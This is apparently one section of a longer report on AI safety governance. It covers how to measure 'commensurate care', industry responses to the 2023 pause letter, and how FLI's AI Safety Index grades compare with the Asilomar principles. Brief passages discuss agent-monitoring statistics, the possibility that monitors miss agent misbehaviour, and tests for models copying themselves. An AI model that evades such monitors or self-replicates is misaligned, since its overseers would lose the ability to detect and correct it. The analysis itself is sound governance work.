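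A percentage also doesn't show when the safety work happened. Gan simulated a laboratory that starts by devoting 5% of its computing power to safety and has an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the share to about 15% throughout reduced the chance to 58%. Concentrating the extra work in the early months, with the same effect on customers, reduced it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risks. These numbers come from assumptions rather than evidence, but the point about timing is plausible, and a one-week snapshot cannot capture it.

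### Money, staff and papers

Direct figures for safety spending are scarcer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety policies, quotes a section of Amazon's headed "Investments in advanced AI safety R&D". The section mentions a laboratory in San Francisco and a research competition but gives no amounts. A company can describe its investments at length in this way without giving readers the information they need to judge whether those investments are commensurate.

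Headcount has the same labeling problem, and a large safety team may have no say over what the company releases. It is also becoming a worse guide as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A safety team of 50 people with capable AI agents and plenty of computing power may now do more than a team of 200 without them. None of Anthropic's three published measurements is a headcount.

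Outsiders can at least count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post from January, used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised the blogger given Anthropic's reputation. The fall might mean only that Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more. The method counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and a title gives little information about a paper. Still, unlike the 6% figure, it needs no cooperation from the companies.

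### Tests and safeguards

Tests before release come closer to what most people would call care. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a company could match the work of two leading outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, for about $25 million a year. That is at most a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which was then still to come and was guessed at $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing is therefore a poor sign of commensurate *resources*, since a company could run every test that outsiders ask for at little expense. People inside AI laboratories told the blogger that the larger burden would be complexity and staff time.

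A count of tests or reports also leaves out their quality. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey cited in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. On a checklist, Anthropic would have received credit for the report despite these faults. METR could find them only because Anthropic had published the report and let METR examine it.

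Budgets and tests also don't show whether safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The cost of developing the filters would count towards the company's safety spending whether or not they were running.

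Some of Anthropic's measurements cover safeguards in operation. Its real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to IT之家. Other monitors, which check conversations afterward, flagged roughly 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. Such figures are better measures than budget shares, but they are hard to interpret. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior.

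A company can also show care by delaying a release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Its registration statement mentions delayed releases. A delay reduces revenue and may weaken the company's market position, but it adds nothing to the safety budget. Judged by that budget, a company that waited three months could appear less careful than one that hired ten more researchers.

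### Why principles guide so little

Scholars of AI ethics had raised the general version of this problem by 2019. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the field had copied the principles of medical ethics without the conditions that make them work. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and owe duties to those patients. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing boards. AI developers had little of this, so Mittelstadt warned against celebrating a consensus on principles that hid deep political and moral disagreement.

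Aviation has a tested way to put "commensurate" care into practice. The AI Futures Project notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Engineers can work to that limit because they know how parts fail and what it costs to make them fail less often. AI developers have no comparable knowledge, which is the missing k in the worked example. The AI Futures Project gives a 1% chance per month of losing control for good as an example of a ceiling, but calls that level enormously high.

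Principles also conflict. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge argued that lists of principles are of little use until people face the tensions between them. In Gan's model, computing power for safety has to come from customers or from research on better models, but under Principle 14 AI should benefit as many people as possible. The Asilomar text contains no rule for how much benefit to give up for how much safety.

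Some experimental evidence suggests that principles change decisions little even when people have them in mind. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery. That group's decisions showed no observable difference from the control group's. The exercise was short and the cases were hypothetical, and a company that has publicly signed a set of principles may feel more pressure than a student reading a code. But the code is far more detailed than the Asilomar principles.

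The usual defence, and a fair one, is that vague wording made wide agreement possible. A principle that a third of research budgets should go to safety would almost certainly have failed the 90% rule at Asilomar, and a principle nobody signed would have been useless. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a related case in *Bridging the gap* (2021), using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same practical step for different reasons. They thought such agreements could let researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about distant ones cooperate on policy.

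Stix and Maas had in mind agreement on a practical step that people could back for different reasons. Principle 20 is nearly the reverse, since its signers agreed on a reason, that the stakes may be very large, and left the practical step open. The pause letter came closer because it named such a step, but the laboratory leaders did not sign it.

The signers could have agreed, without setting a fixed percentage, that each developer should publish its own estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much its safety spending reduces the risk. A developer that doubted the danger could still have put the likelihood at zero, but others could have asked for its reasoning. By late 2026 Anthropic was publishing a rating of its catastrophic risks and the share of its research computing that went to safety. It had not estimated how much another billion dollars of safety spending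 would reduce those risks, and it is doubtful that anyone could.

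## What did AI developers do after the pause letter?

A pause is easier to check than a standard of "commensurate care". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked every laboratory to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months from 22 March 2023, so by late September outsiders could check whether any had stopped. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Google spent part of the period training a model meant to rival GPT-4. But much of what journalists later listed as defiance was outside the scope of FLI's request.

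### What the laboratories built

The Future of Life Institute had explained in its FAQ that it wanted only the few developers able to go beyond GPT-4 to hold off, and was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023), which compared the supposed pause to a "firing gun", counts Adobe's image generator, San Francisco's robotaxis and a Coca-Cola flavour among the period's advances. These show that the industry was booming, but not whether any laboratory trained a stronger model than GPT-4.

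Of the AI companies, Google most clearly went against FLI's request. In May it announced that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it introduced it, reporting that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2. *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (Hurst, 2023) cited these releases as evidence that the major players had not paused. Neither model was as capable overall as GPT-4, so neither release broke the terms of the request. But according to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that Meta was preparing a model about as capable as OpenAI's best. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing.

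The companies published more about safety in these months than they had before. In July, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House, among them a promise to have their systems tested before release. On 19 September, three days before the letter's six months ended, Anthropic published a safety framework in which it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI published the first version of its own framework in December.

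Anthropic's pledge came closest to what FLI wanted, since Anthropic accepted that a developer might have to stop. But Anthropic would decide for itself when it had to stop, and in September 2023 it judged that it could continue. None of the White House commitments required a company to slow its training. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task" (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

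### What the companies replied

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave one of the first direct responses to the letter in a podcast interview published on 31 March. Asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported that Pichai saw no effective way to pause without governments. He liked the spirit of the letter, which he saw as a conversation starter, and supported regulation. Microsoft declined to comment.

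Other executives rejected more of the letter's case. Mollman wrote in June that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI startup Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and thought it absurd to spend so much time debating human extinction. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the chatbot maker Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

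Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on 13 April, by video link to an event at MIT. He complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and objected that an earlier version had accused OpenAI of already training GPT-5. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* quotes him as saying, "We are not, and won't for some time." On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months.

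Together, the two statements cover nearly all of the period FLI had named. If both were true, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during that time, and a defender of the company could say it had done what FLI asked.

That would still not have been a pause in FLI's sense, because FLI's limit applied to any system more powerful than GPT-4 and Altman spoke only about GPT-5. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported that he also said at the MIT event that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and "We'll make them better in other ways." A company that expects to improve its models in other ways gives up little by not starting a bigger training run.

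Altman was also describing a schedule, which OpenAI could have changed the following week without breaking a promise. Nobody outside the company could check what it was training. FLI had asked for a public and verifiable halt by all the key developers. A gap between training runs at one company, while Google was training Gemini, met none of those conditions.

The other half of Altman's reply is stronger. He said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues FLI had left out. In late March, for example, OpenAI had released plugins that let its models browse the internet. Gary Marcus, who signed the letter and testified beside Altman in May, told the senators that the plugins had led within weeks to Auto-GPT, another developer's open-source software that gives a model access to source code and the internet. He said it frightened him. His testimony, in the U.S. Senate's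 *Senate Hearing 118-037*, supports Altman's point that a limit on training does not address some of the danger. But OpenAI was releasing its own products built on GPT-4, and Altman did not offer to hold them back.

Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* quotes him as saying that OpenAI studied GPT-4's safety for more than six months between finishing its training and releasing it. That delayed the release by as long as the pause FLI proposed. But the delay came before the letter, and the safety check came before release, whereas FLI wanted one before training.

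At the Senate hearing, Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful systems. He suggested setting the threshold by computing power or, preferably, by dangerous abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. He told the senators that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time, and not for "what these models are capable of today". FLI, by contrast, had said that the time for outside review and limits was now. CryptoSlate reported that Altman and the other industry witness, from IBM, rejected a moratorium.

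### What the organisers and signatories had expected

Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said he had not expected the companies to stop. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but that competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom" and "no company can pause alone". He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

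After the letter's main demand failed, Tegmark, its organiser, had an obvious reason to say that he had never counted on it. In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI had described a pause by the competing companies as its "central hope". Tegmark did not contradict the FAQ, since one can hope for something without expecting it, but few readers of the letter would have guessed that he thought the companies would refuse.

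Better evidence comes from the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned, mostly in April and early May 2023, when the six months had barely begun and hindsight could not yet affect the answers. The two students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered questionnaires to people with less time. The contributors later read and approved how the paper presented them.

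Hardly any of these signatories had expected a pause when they signed, and Alessandro Perilli, who ran a British research firm, doubted that anyone who signed had. Some did want a pause, while others thought a six-month pause was the wrong remedy. Many worried more about misinformation or jobs than about human extinction.

Their reasons for signing fit Tegmark's account. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators, saying, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He suspected they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

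The paper was coursework, and people who agreed to an interview may have had more complicated views than those who ignored the email. But the finding that the interviewees had not expected the labs to stop does not depend on a precise percentage.

Tegmark's explanation, that competition kept companies from pausing when they wanted to, is harder to confirm. It fits Pichai's reply closely, but not those of Gomez, who thought the worry was misplaced, or Altman, who disagreed with FLI about what to restrict. The private conversations can't be checked. A leader who wanted a joint pause could also have publicly offered to stop if the others did, at little risk, because the company could have carried on if its rivals refused. No head of a leading laboratory seems to have made that offer in 2023.

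Some critics thought that even a joint pause by Western companies would fail. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that spring to warn about AI, opposed the pause because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", Mollman reported. FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Tegmark later said that China had restricted its own technology companies more than the United States had. Those replies make a short pause look less risky, but they leave open how to get competitors to agree to it.

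### Did the letter succeed indirectly?

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It reported that the EU had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings and polls had shown widespread concern. Tegmark also credited the letter with helping to cause a political awakening that included the British government's plan for an AI safety summit in November.

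These events followed the letter, but they also followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By then, millions of people had used a chatbot that could write essays and computer code. Politicians had reason to ask questions even without the letter, which was itself a response to GPT-4. Good Morning America attributed the greater attention to AI risk to "major breakthroughs like ChatGPT", and the subcommittee's best-known witness in May was the head of OpenAI.

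The best evidence for FLI's claim is therefore that some officials referred to the letter. According to Hurst, it was cited at a Senate hearing and the European Parliament sent a formal reply. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, referred to it indirectly on 30 March, when it opened an appeal to governments by mentioning the call from more than 1,000 technology workers for a pause.

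FLI used the UNESCO appeal as an example of its influence, saying that the agency had "leveraged our letter". That is a fair description, since UNESCO used the letter's publicity, but the agency did not take up the proposed pause. It asked governments to carry out its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states had adopted in November 2021. In its release, reprinted in Coordinates as *UNESCO calls on all Governments to implement Global Ethical Framework* (2023), UNESCO said that the Recommendation already provided "all the necessary safeguards". FLI believed that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist and that laboratories should stop while experts wrote them.

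FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, told Hurst that the institute had argued that the AI Act must cover general models like the GPT series ever since the European Commission proposed the law in 2021. FLI may well have influenced the law, but if so, its lobbying probably did as much as the letter, and ChatGPT had made the argument easier to win.

The 30 May statement on extinction risk is a serious rival to the letter as an explanation for the British summit. The government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement and eleven weeks after the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement but not backed the letter, so a minister could cite the industry's leaders in support of a meeting. Tegmark might answer that the letter made the statement possible by making it respectable to voice alarm. That may be true of some signatories, but Hinton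 signed the statement after rejecting the pause, so he at least did not need to be persuaded of FLI's proposal.

The letter probably brought the argument forward and gave people a concrete proposal to attack or defend. Axios similarly judged that FLI had failed to secure a pause but had helped make deep fears about AI normal to express. The available evidence can't separate the letter's effect from that of the AI products themselves. Polls from the summer of 2023 don't settle the question, because by then the public had encountered ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter and the extinction statement within a few months.

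The debate had not yet constrained the companies either. Marcus complained in FLI's September statement that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", with no new laws passed and no major company committed to openness about its training data. By then Aguirre, too, was placing his hopes in the British summit, which he called the best chance of slowing AI down. As the summit approached, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and they did. They had not paused when FLI asked, but publishing a policy was much easier, and this request came from a government.

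### Did any company answer the appeal to Asilomar?

No executive mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles in the replies that reporters quoted. Pichai talked about coordination, Altman about technical detail and GPT-5, and Gomez about feasibility. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the principles, apparently did not reply in public. Executives may have discussed the principles in private, but there is no public sign that any company felt obliged to explain how its conduct fitted Principle 20.

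Some developers endorsed the same idea in other words. Altman said at MIT that "the safety bar has got to increase" as AI becomes more capable, which is close to saying that care should be commensurate with the stakes. Anthropic's framework applied a similar idea through a set of levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company based these on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

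FLI's September statement does not mention the 2017 principles, even though eight prominent signatories contributed comments on what should happen next. FLI published a list of questions for AI companies to answer, together with the companies' own statements about the risks. Aguirre also based his accusation on those statements, saying that the companies "acknowledge massive risks, safety concerns, and the potential need for a pause" but would not say when or how a slowdown might happen.

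## Do the institute's company scorecards still use the 2017 principles?

When the pause letter did not stop the laboratories, FLI began publishing scorecards. For the AI Safety Index, FLI gathers evidence about each company, and outside experts use it to grade the company from A to F. The evidence includes safety tests, whistleblowing policies and promises that companies made at summits, but FLI does not name the 2017 principles in its lists of indicators. Most of the 23 principles overlap in substance with some indicator, but Principle 5, on avoiding a race, does not, even though the race between laboratories was one of the pause letter's main complaints.

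### From policy proposals to companies

FLI's first scorecard, the Governance Scorecard, compared AI policy proposals, not companies. It came out in autumn 2023, as governments prepared for the British summit.

In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, in which seven experts graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) using 42 indicators. FLI's staff had collected the evidence between May and November from company documents, research papers and news reports, and had sent each company an 85-question survey. Only xAI and Zhipu filled it in. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta replied with links to published material, and OpenAI declined to share anything.

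FLI chose indicators by two criteria. Academics and policymakers had to widely recognise the practice being measured as part of safety or responsible conduct, and the available evidence had to show meaningful differences between companies. Most of the Asilomar principles would be hard to fit to the second criterion. For example, every company graded could claim to manage advanced AI with commensurate care, and a grader would have no way to tell the claims apart.

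The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, covered seven companies, including the newly added Chinese developer DeepSeek. Six experts did the grading, according to an institute newsletter. In December 2025 the institute added Alibaba Cloud and used 35 indicators. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, added the French company Mistral and covered nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

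### What the experts grade

The index has had six domains since the start, though FLI has renamed two of them. In the July 2026 edition they were:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators), on how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks or copying themselves, and whether independent outsiders test them before release.
- Current Harms (9), on how models score on safety benchmarks, how well a company protects users' privacy, how it responds to serious incidents, and whether it supplies armed forces.
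- Safety Frameworks (4), on the policies in which companies set out what dangers they look for and what they will do about them.
- Existential Safety (4), on whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and on its research towards one.
- Governance & Accountability (4), on the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
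- Information Sharing (10), on what a company discloses, which voluntary agreements it has joined and what it does about proposed safety laws.

The scorecards' indicators have changed more than their domain headings. In 2024 the governance domain had ten indicators, including ones on the company's mission statement, board of directors and terms of service. By July 2026 it had four, three of them on whistleblowing. FLI also dropped indicators on carbon offsets and on the collection of training data from websites.

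The 2024 grading scales come closer to the idea of commensurate care than a budget share does. For existential safety, an A required "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI. A company earned a C if its strategy would probably work, a D if the strategy might reduce some large risks, and an F if it had no strategy or a useless one. In effect, FLI asked the experts to compare a company's precautions with the danger, as Principle 21 requires. Nobody can calculate whether an alignment strategy will "probably" work, so a grade is the average of several experts' informed guesses, but the experts were at least judging likely results.

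### The results

The table gives each company's overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The letter in brackets is its grade for existential safety. The table has only overall scores for July 2025, but no company scored above a D for existential safety that summer.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
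| Anthropic | 2.13 (D+) | 2.64 | 2.67 (D) | 2.66 (D+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D-) | 2.10 | 2.31 (D) | 2.28 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D) | 1.76 | 2.08 (D) | 2.01 (D) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 | 1.10 (F) | 1.32 (F) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (F) | 0.62 | 1.12 (F) | 0.88 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (F) | 0.87 (F) |
| xAI | 0.75 (F) | 1.23 | 1.17 (F) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 (F) | 0.47 (F) |
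| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic has come first in every edition, but no company has scored above a C+. OpenAI has improved the most, by almost a full point, all of it between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions. Between December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's score rose, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point. Small changes in score mean little because FLI changed some of the indicators and experts between editions.

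Existential safety is the domain closest to Principle 20, and the best grade in it was a D+ in both December 2024 and July 2026. In the later report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that no company exceeded a C-, which is true, but the highest grade in the accompanying table is a D+. According to FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), every company in that edition was racing towards AGI or superintelligence without an explicit plan to control it. By July 2026 the experts had found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which they put ahead of the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

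In 2024 the experts assessed OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which FLI had quoted against the company in the pause letter. They found its high-level principles reasonable but did not think they amounted to a plan, and OpenAI got a D- for existential safety. The experts would presumably give even less credit to a 2017 list that a company's staff signed as individuals than to principles the company wrote for its own technology.

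### Looking for Asilomar in the index

The December 2024 report does not mention Asilomar in its main text or in its appendices, which reproduce the experts' grading sheets and the company survey. FLI did use other open letters as evidence. On the governance sheet, it recorded that Google DeepMind had signed FLI's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. On the communications sheet, it listed the leaders who had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and noted that Musk had signed the pause letter.

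Hassabis and Musk had also signed the Asilomar principles, but FLI left that off the sheet without giving a reason. One possible reason is that the signatures would have been misleading. Yann LeCun of Meta appears on early lists of signatories, yet the same sheet quotes him calling fears of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Meta got an F for that domain, partly because its leaders dismissed extreme risks. A grader who gave Meta credit for LeCun's signature would have misjudged the company's public position.

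The Future of Life Institute wrote that the domains in the July 2026 edition echo principles in frameworks that include the EU's Code of Practice and the G7's Hiroshima Process. It did not name the Asilomar principles among them. The Code is voluntary, and AI developers can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Hiroshima Process, companies report on their safety and governance practices to a scheme run for the G7 countries.

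FLI conceded that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategies for existential risk, so it justified that domain by citing leading researchers, including a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The 2017 principles would have been a natural source here, since they came out of FLI's own conference and Principle 21 mentions existential risks by name. FLI's choice of a recent paper instead suggests that it no longer expects the principles to persuade the index's readers.

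FLI gave the experts a comparison of the indicators with the relevant parts of the EU Code and of three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315). It offered the comparison as background and told the experts to use their own judgment.

### How the indicators match the principles

The comparison in the next table is an interpretation and does not come from FLI. An indicator counts as a match if a company could improve its grade by doing at least part of what the principle recommends. Many of the matches are loose.

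| Principle | Nearest indicators, December 2024 | Nearest indicators, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Research Goal | Mission statement; company structure | Company structure and mandate |
| 2 Research Funding | Safety research; support for external safety research | Technical safety research; support for external safety research |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | Testimonies to policymakers; lobbying | Policy engagement on safety regulations |
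| 4 Research Culture | Support for external safety research | Support for external safety research |
| 5 Race Avoidance | None | None |
| 6 Safety | Most of Risk Assessment; safety benchmarks | Most of Risk Assessment; safety benchmarks |
| 7 Failure Transparency | None | Serious incident reporting; major safety incidents |
| 8 Judicial Transparency | None | None |
| 9 Responsibility | Terms of service | Major safety incidents |
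| 10 Value Alignment | Control and alignment strategy | Existential safety strategy; behaviour specification |
| 11 Human Values | A benchmark covering fairness and ethics | The same benchmark |
| 12 Personal Privacy | Privacy of user inputs | User privacy |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | Military and intelligence uses | Military use; user privacy |
| 14 Shared Benefit | None | None |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | None | None |
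| 16 Human Control | Control and alignment strategy | Internal monitoring and control |
| 17 Non-subversion | Watermarking; tests for persuasion | Watermarking; tests for influence operations |
| 18 AI Arms Race | Military and intelligence uses | Military use |
| 19 Capability Caution | None | None |
| 20 Importance | Existential safety strategy (whole domain) | Existential Safety (whole domain) |
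| 21 Risks | Safety Frameworks (whole domain) | Safety Frameworks (whole domain) |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Dangerous capability tests; risk thresholds | Dangerous capability tests; internal monitoring and control |
| 23 Common Good | Mission statement; company structure | Company structure and mandate; Superintelligence Statement |

On this reading, 18 of the 23 principles had some counterpart in July 2026, one more than in 2024. The addition is Principle 7, that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. It gained a partial match when FLI began recording serious incidents and companies' responses to them.

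Principle 2 matches FLI's indicator only loosely, because the principle is a call for funding and the indicator tracks published research. FLI itself called the number of publications "a crude measurement". The 2024 survey did include a question about the share of technical staff working on safety. xAI had no safety team yet, "but interviews starting". Zhipu answered 5% and reported a team of 50, but 48 of them worked on content security, so the 5% seems to include very few people working on the dangers that Principles 20 to 22 describe.

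Two of the five gaps are unsurprising. Principle 8 concerns AI in judicial decisions, which applies to courts more than to the developers of general-purpose models. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, and graders can't easily observe what a company assumes.

The absence of Principle 5 matters more. The index judges companies one at a time, but cooperation involves several of them. FLI did record one relevant promise in 2024, in its evidence on mission statements. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it. But no indicator assessed whether any of the companies had worked with rivals to prevent corner-cutting.

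The July 2026 report nonetheless discusses the race between companies throughout. Experts objected that companies' safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards when competitors do without them, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thought this would encourage a collective race to the bottom. In the introduction, FLI noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Hassabis had said he would support a pause. All of these offers depended on well-resourced rivals in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and no company had committed to go first. An expert could take such an offer into account when grading existential safety, and FLI listed OpenAI's call for global institutions among its progress highlights. But the scorecard has no line for the kind of joint offer that nobody made in 2023.

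Principles 14 and 15, on sharing the benefits and the prosperity that AI creates, have become less prominent in the scorecards since 2024. That year, FLI asked companies in its survey whether they had a plan for redistributing extreme profits to all of humanity. xAI and Zhipu, the only companies that answered, both said no. FLI also reserved the top governance grade for companies set up to put public safety and "broadly distributed benefits" before profit. The July 2026 summary of the governance domain has nothing comparable, and FLI acknowledged that its evidence on current harms did not capture the concentration of power.

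Some indicators go well beyond the 2017 text. Most of the governance domain concerns whistleblowing, but the principles include no protection for employees who report dangers. Bill Hibbard refused to sign in 2017 because the principles did not require developers to tell the public what their systems were for and how they worked. Information Sharing, now the largest domain, covers part of that. Its indicators cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its deployed models and a description of how it intends them to behave. Neither explains how a model works inside, so publishing them still does not meet Hibbard's demand.

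### Promises in place of principles

In 2024 one governance indicator covered compliance with public commitments. FLI listed the promises each company had signed and any sign that it had broken them. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and four had signed the 2023 White House voluntary commitments. The White House text included a promise to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's reward programme excluded flaws in its models, and Meta's covered only some flaws related to privacy. FLI could check the companies' conduct against this promise because it was specific and the companies had made it, but the same check would not have been possible with Principle 20.

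By July 2026, five indicators under Information Sharing had replaced the one on compliance. They record whether a company reports to the Hiroshima Process, has signed the EU Code, adheres to the Seoul commitments, answered FLI's survey, and has endorsed FLI's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. A separate indicator covers what companies do about safety laws.

Of the three, endorsing the Superintelligence Statement would be most like signing the Asilomar principles, because it would only express agreement with an opinion, whereas a company that signs the Seoul commitments or the EU Code makes promises.

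Companies earn little credit just for signing commitments. In December 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the safety frameworks that all six companies had promised at Seoul, and the other three got an F for that domain. By July 2026 five of the nine companies had frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had none, and although they got a little credit for signing relevant commitments, none scored above a D-. One expert dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". Even the companies with frameworks have weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

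The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This is far stricter than the 2017 text, in which Principle 22 demands strict safety measures for AI that improves itself and Principle 23 requires superintelligence to serve widely shared ideals. A company could accept both principles and start developing superintelligence immediately. The Statement is much closer to the rule that FLI added in the pause letter, that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident of its effects. FLI seems to have kept that rule but dropped the 2017 principle that introduced it in the letter.

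Endorsement of the Statement must already have been on FLI's December 2025 list of indicators, within two months of the Statement's publication, because the two indicators FLI added in July 2026 were both about current harms. The indicator is about the company, so it avoids the argument people had over Asilomar about whether the signature of a laboratory's head counts as the laboratory's own.

Endorsing the Statement is an odd measure of safety, though. All the companies in the first edition had declared that they meant to build AGI or superintelligence, and a company with that aim would have to suspend it to endorse the Statement. A very careful company might still think a prohibition is the wrong policy, just as many people who worried about AI in 2023 thought a pause was. The indicator therefore measures agreement with FLI's position at least as much as it measures care. The survey indicator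 has a similar slant, so two of the domain's ten indicators reward a company for its response to FLI itself. The Asilomar principles would have been easier to defend on this point, because industry leaders helped to agree on them.

### What FLI does with Asilomar now

FLI has not disowned the principles. Its recommendations for the 2023 British summit cited Asilomar mainly as evidence of the institute's long experience in bringing AI researchers to agreement. That is a fair use of the conference, but it does not hold companies to the principles. The short description of the institute in the July 2026 index does not mention Asilomar.

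The nearest thing to a new list of principles is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. It was written for lawmakers and the public by people from a much wider range of groups than the AI researchers who dominated the 2017 meeting. It covers human control and the concentration of power, as the Asilomar text did in milder language, and calls for companies to be legally accountable, which the 23 principles avoid. It also repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. FLI collected evidence for the July 2026 index until June, three months after the Declaration appeared, but did not make endorsement of the Declaration an indicator.

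## How far can the scorecards' grades be trusted?

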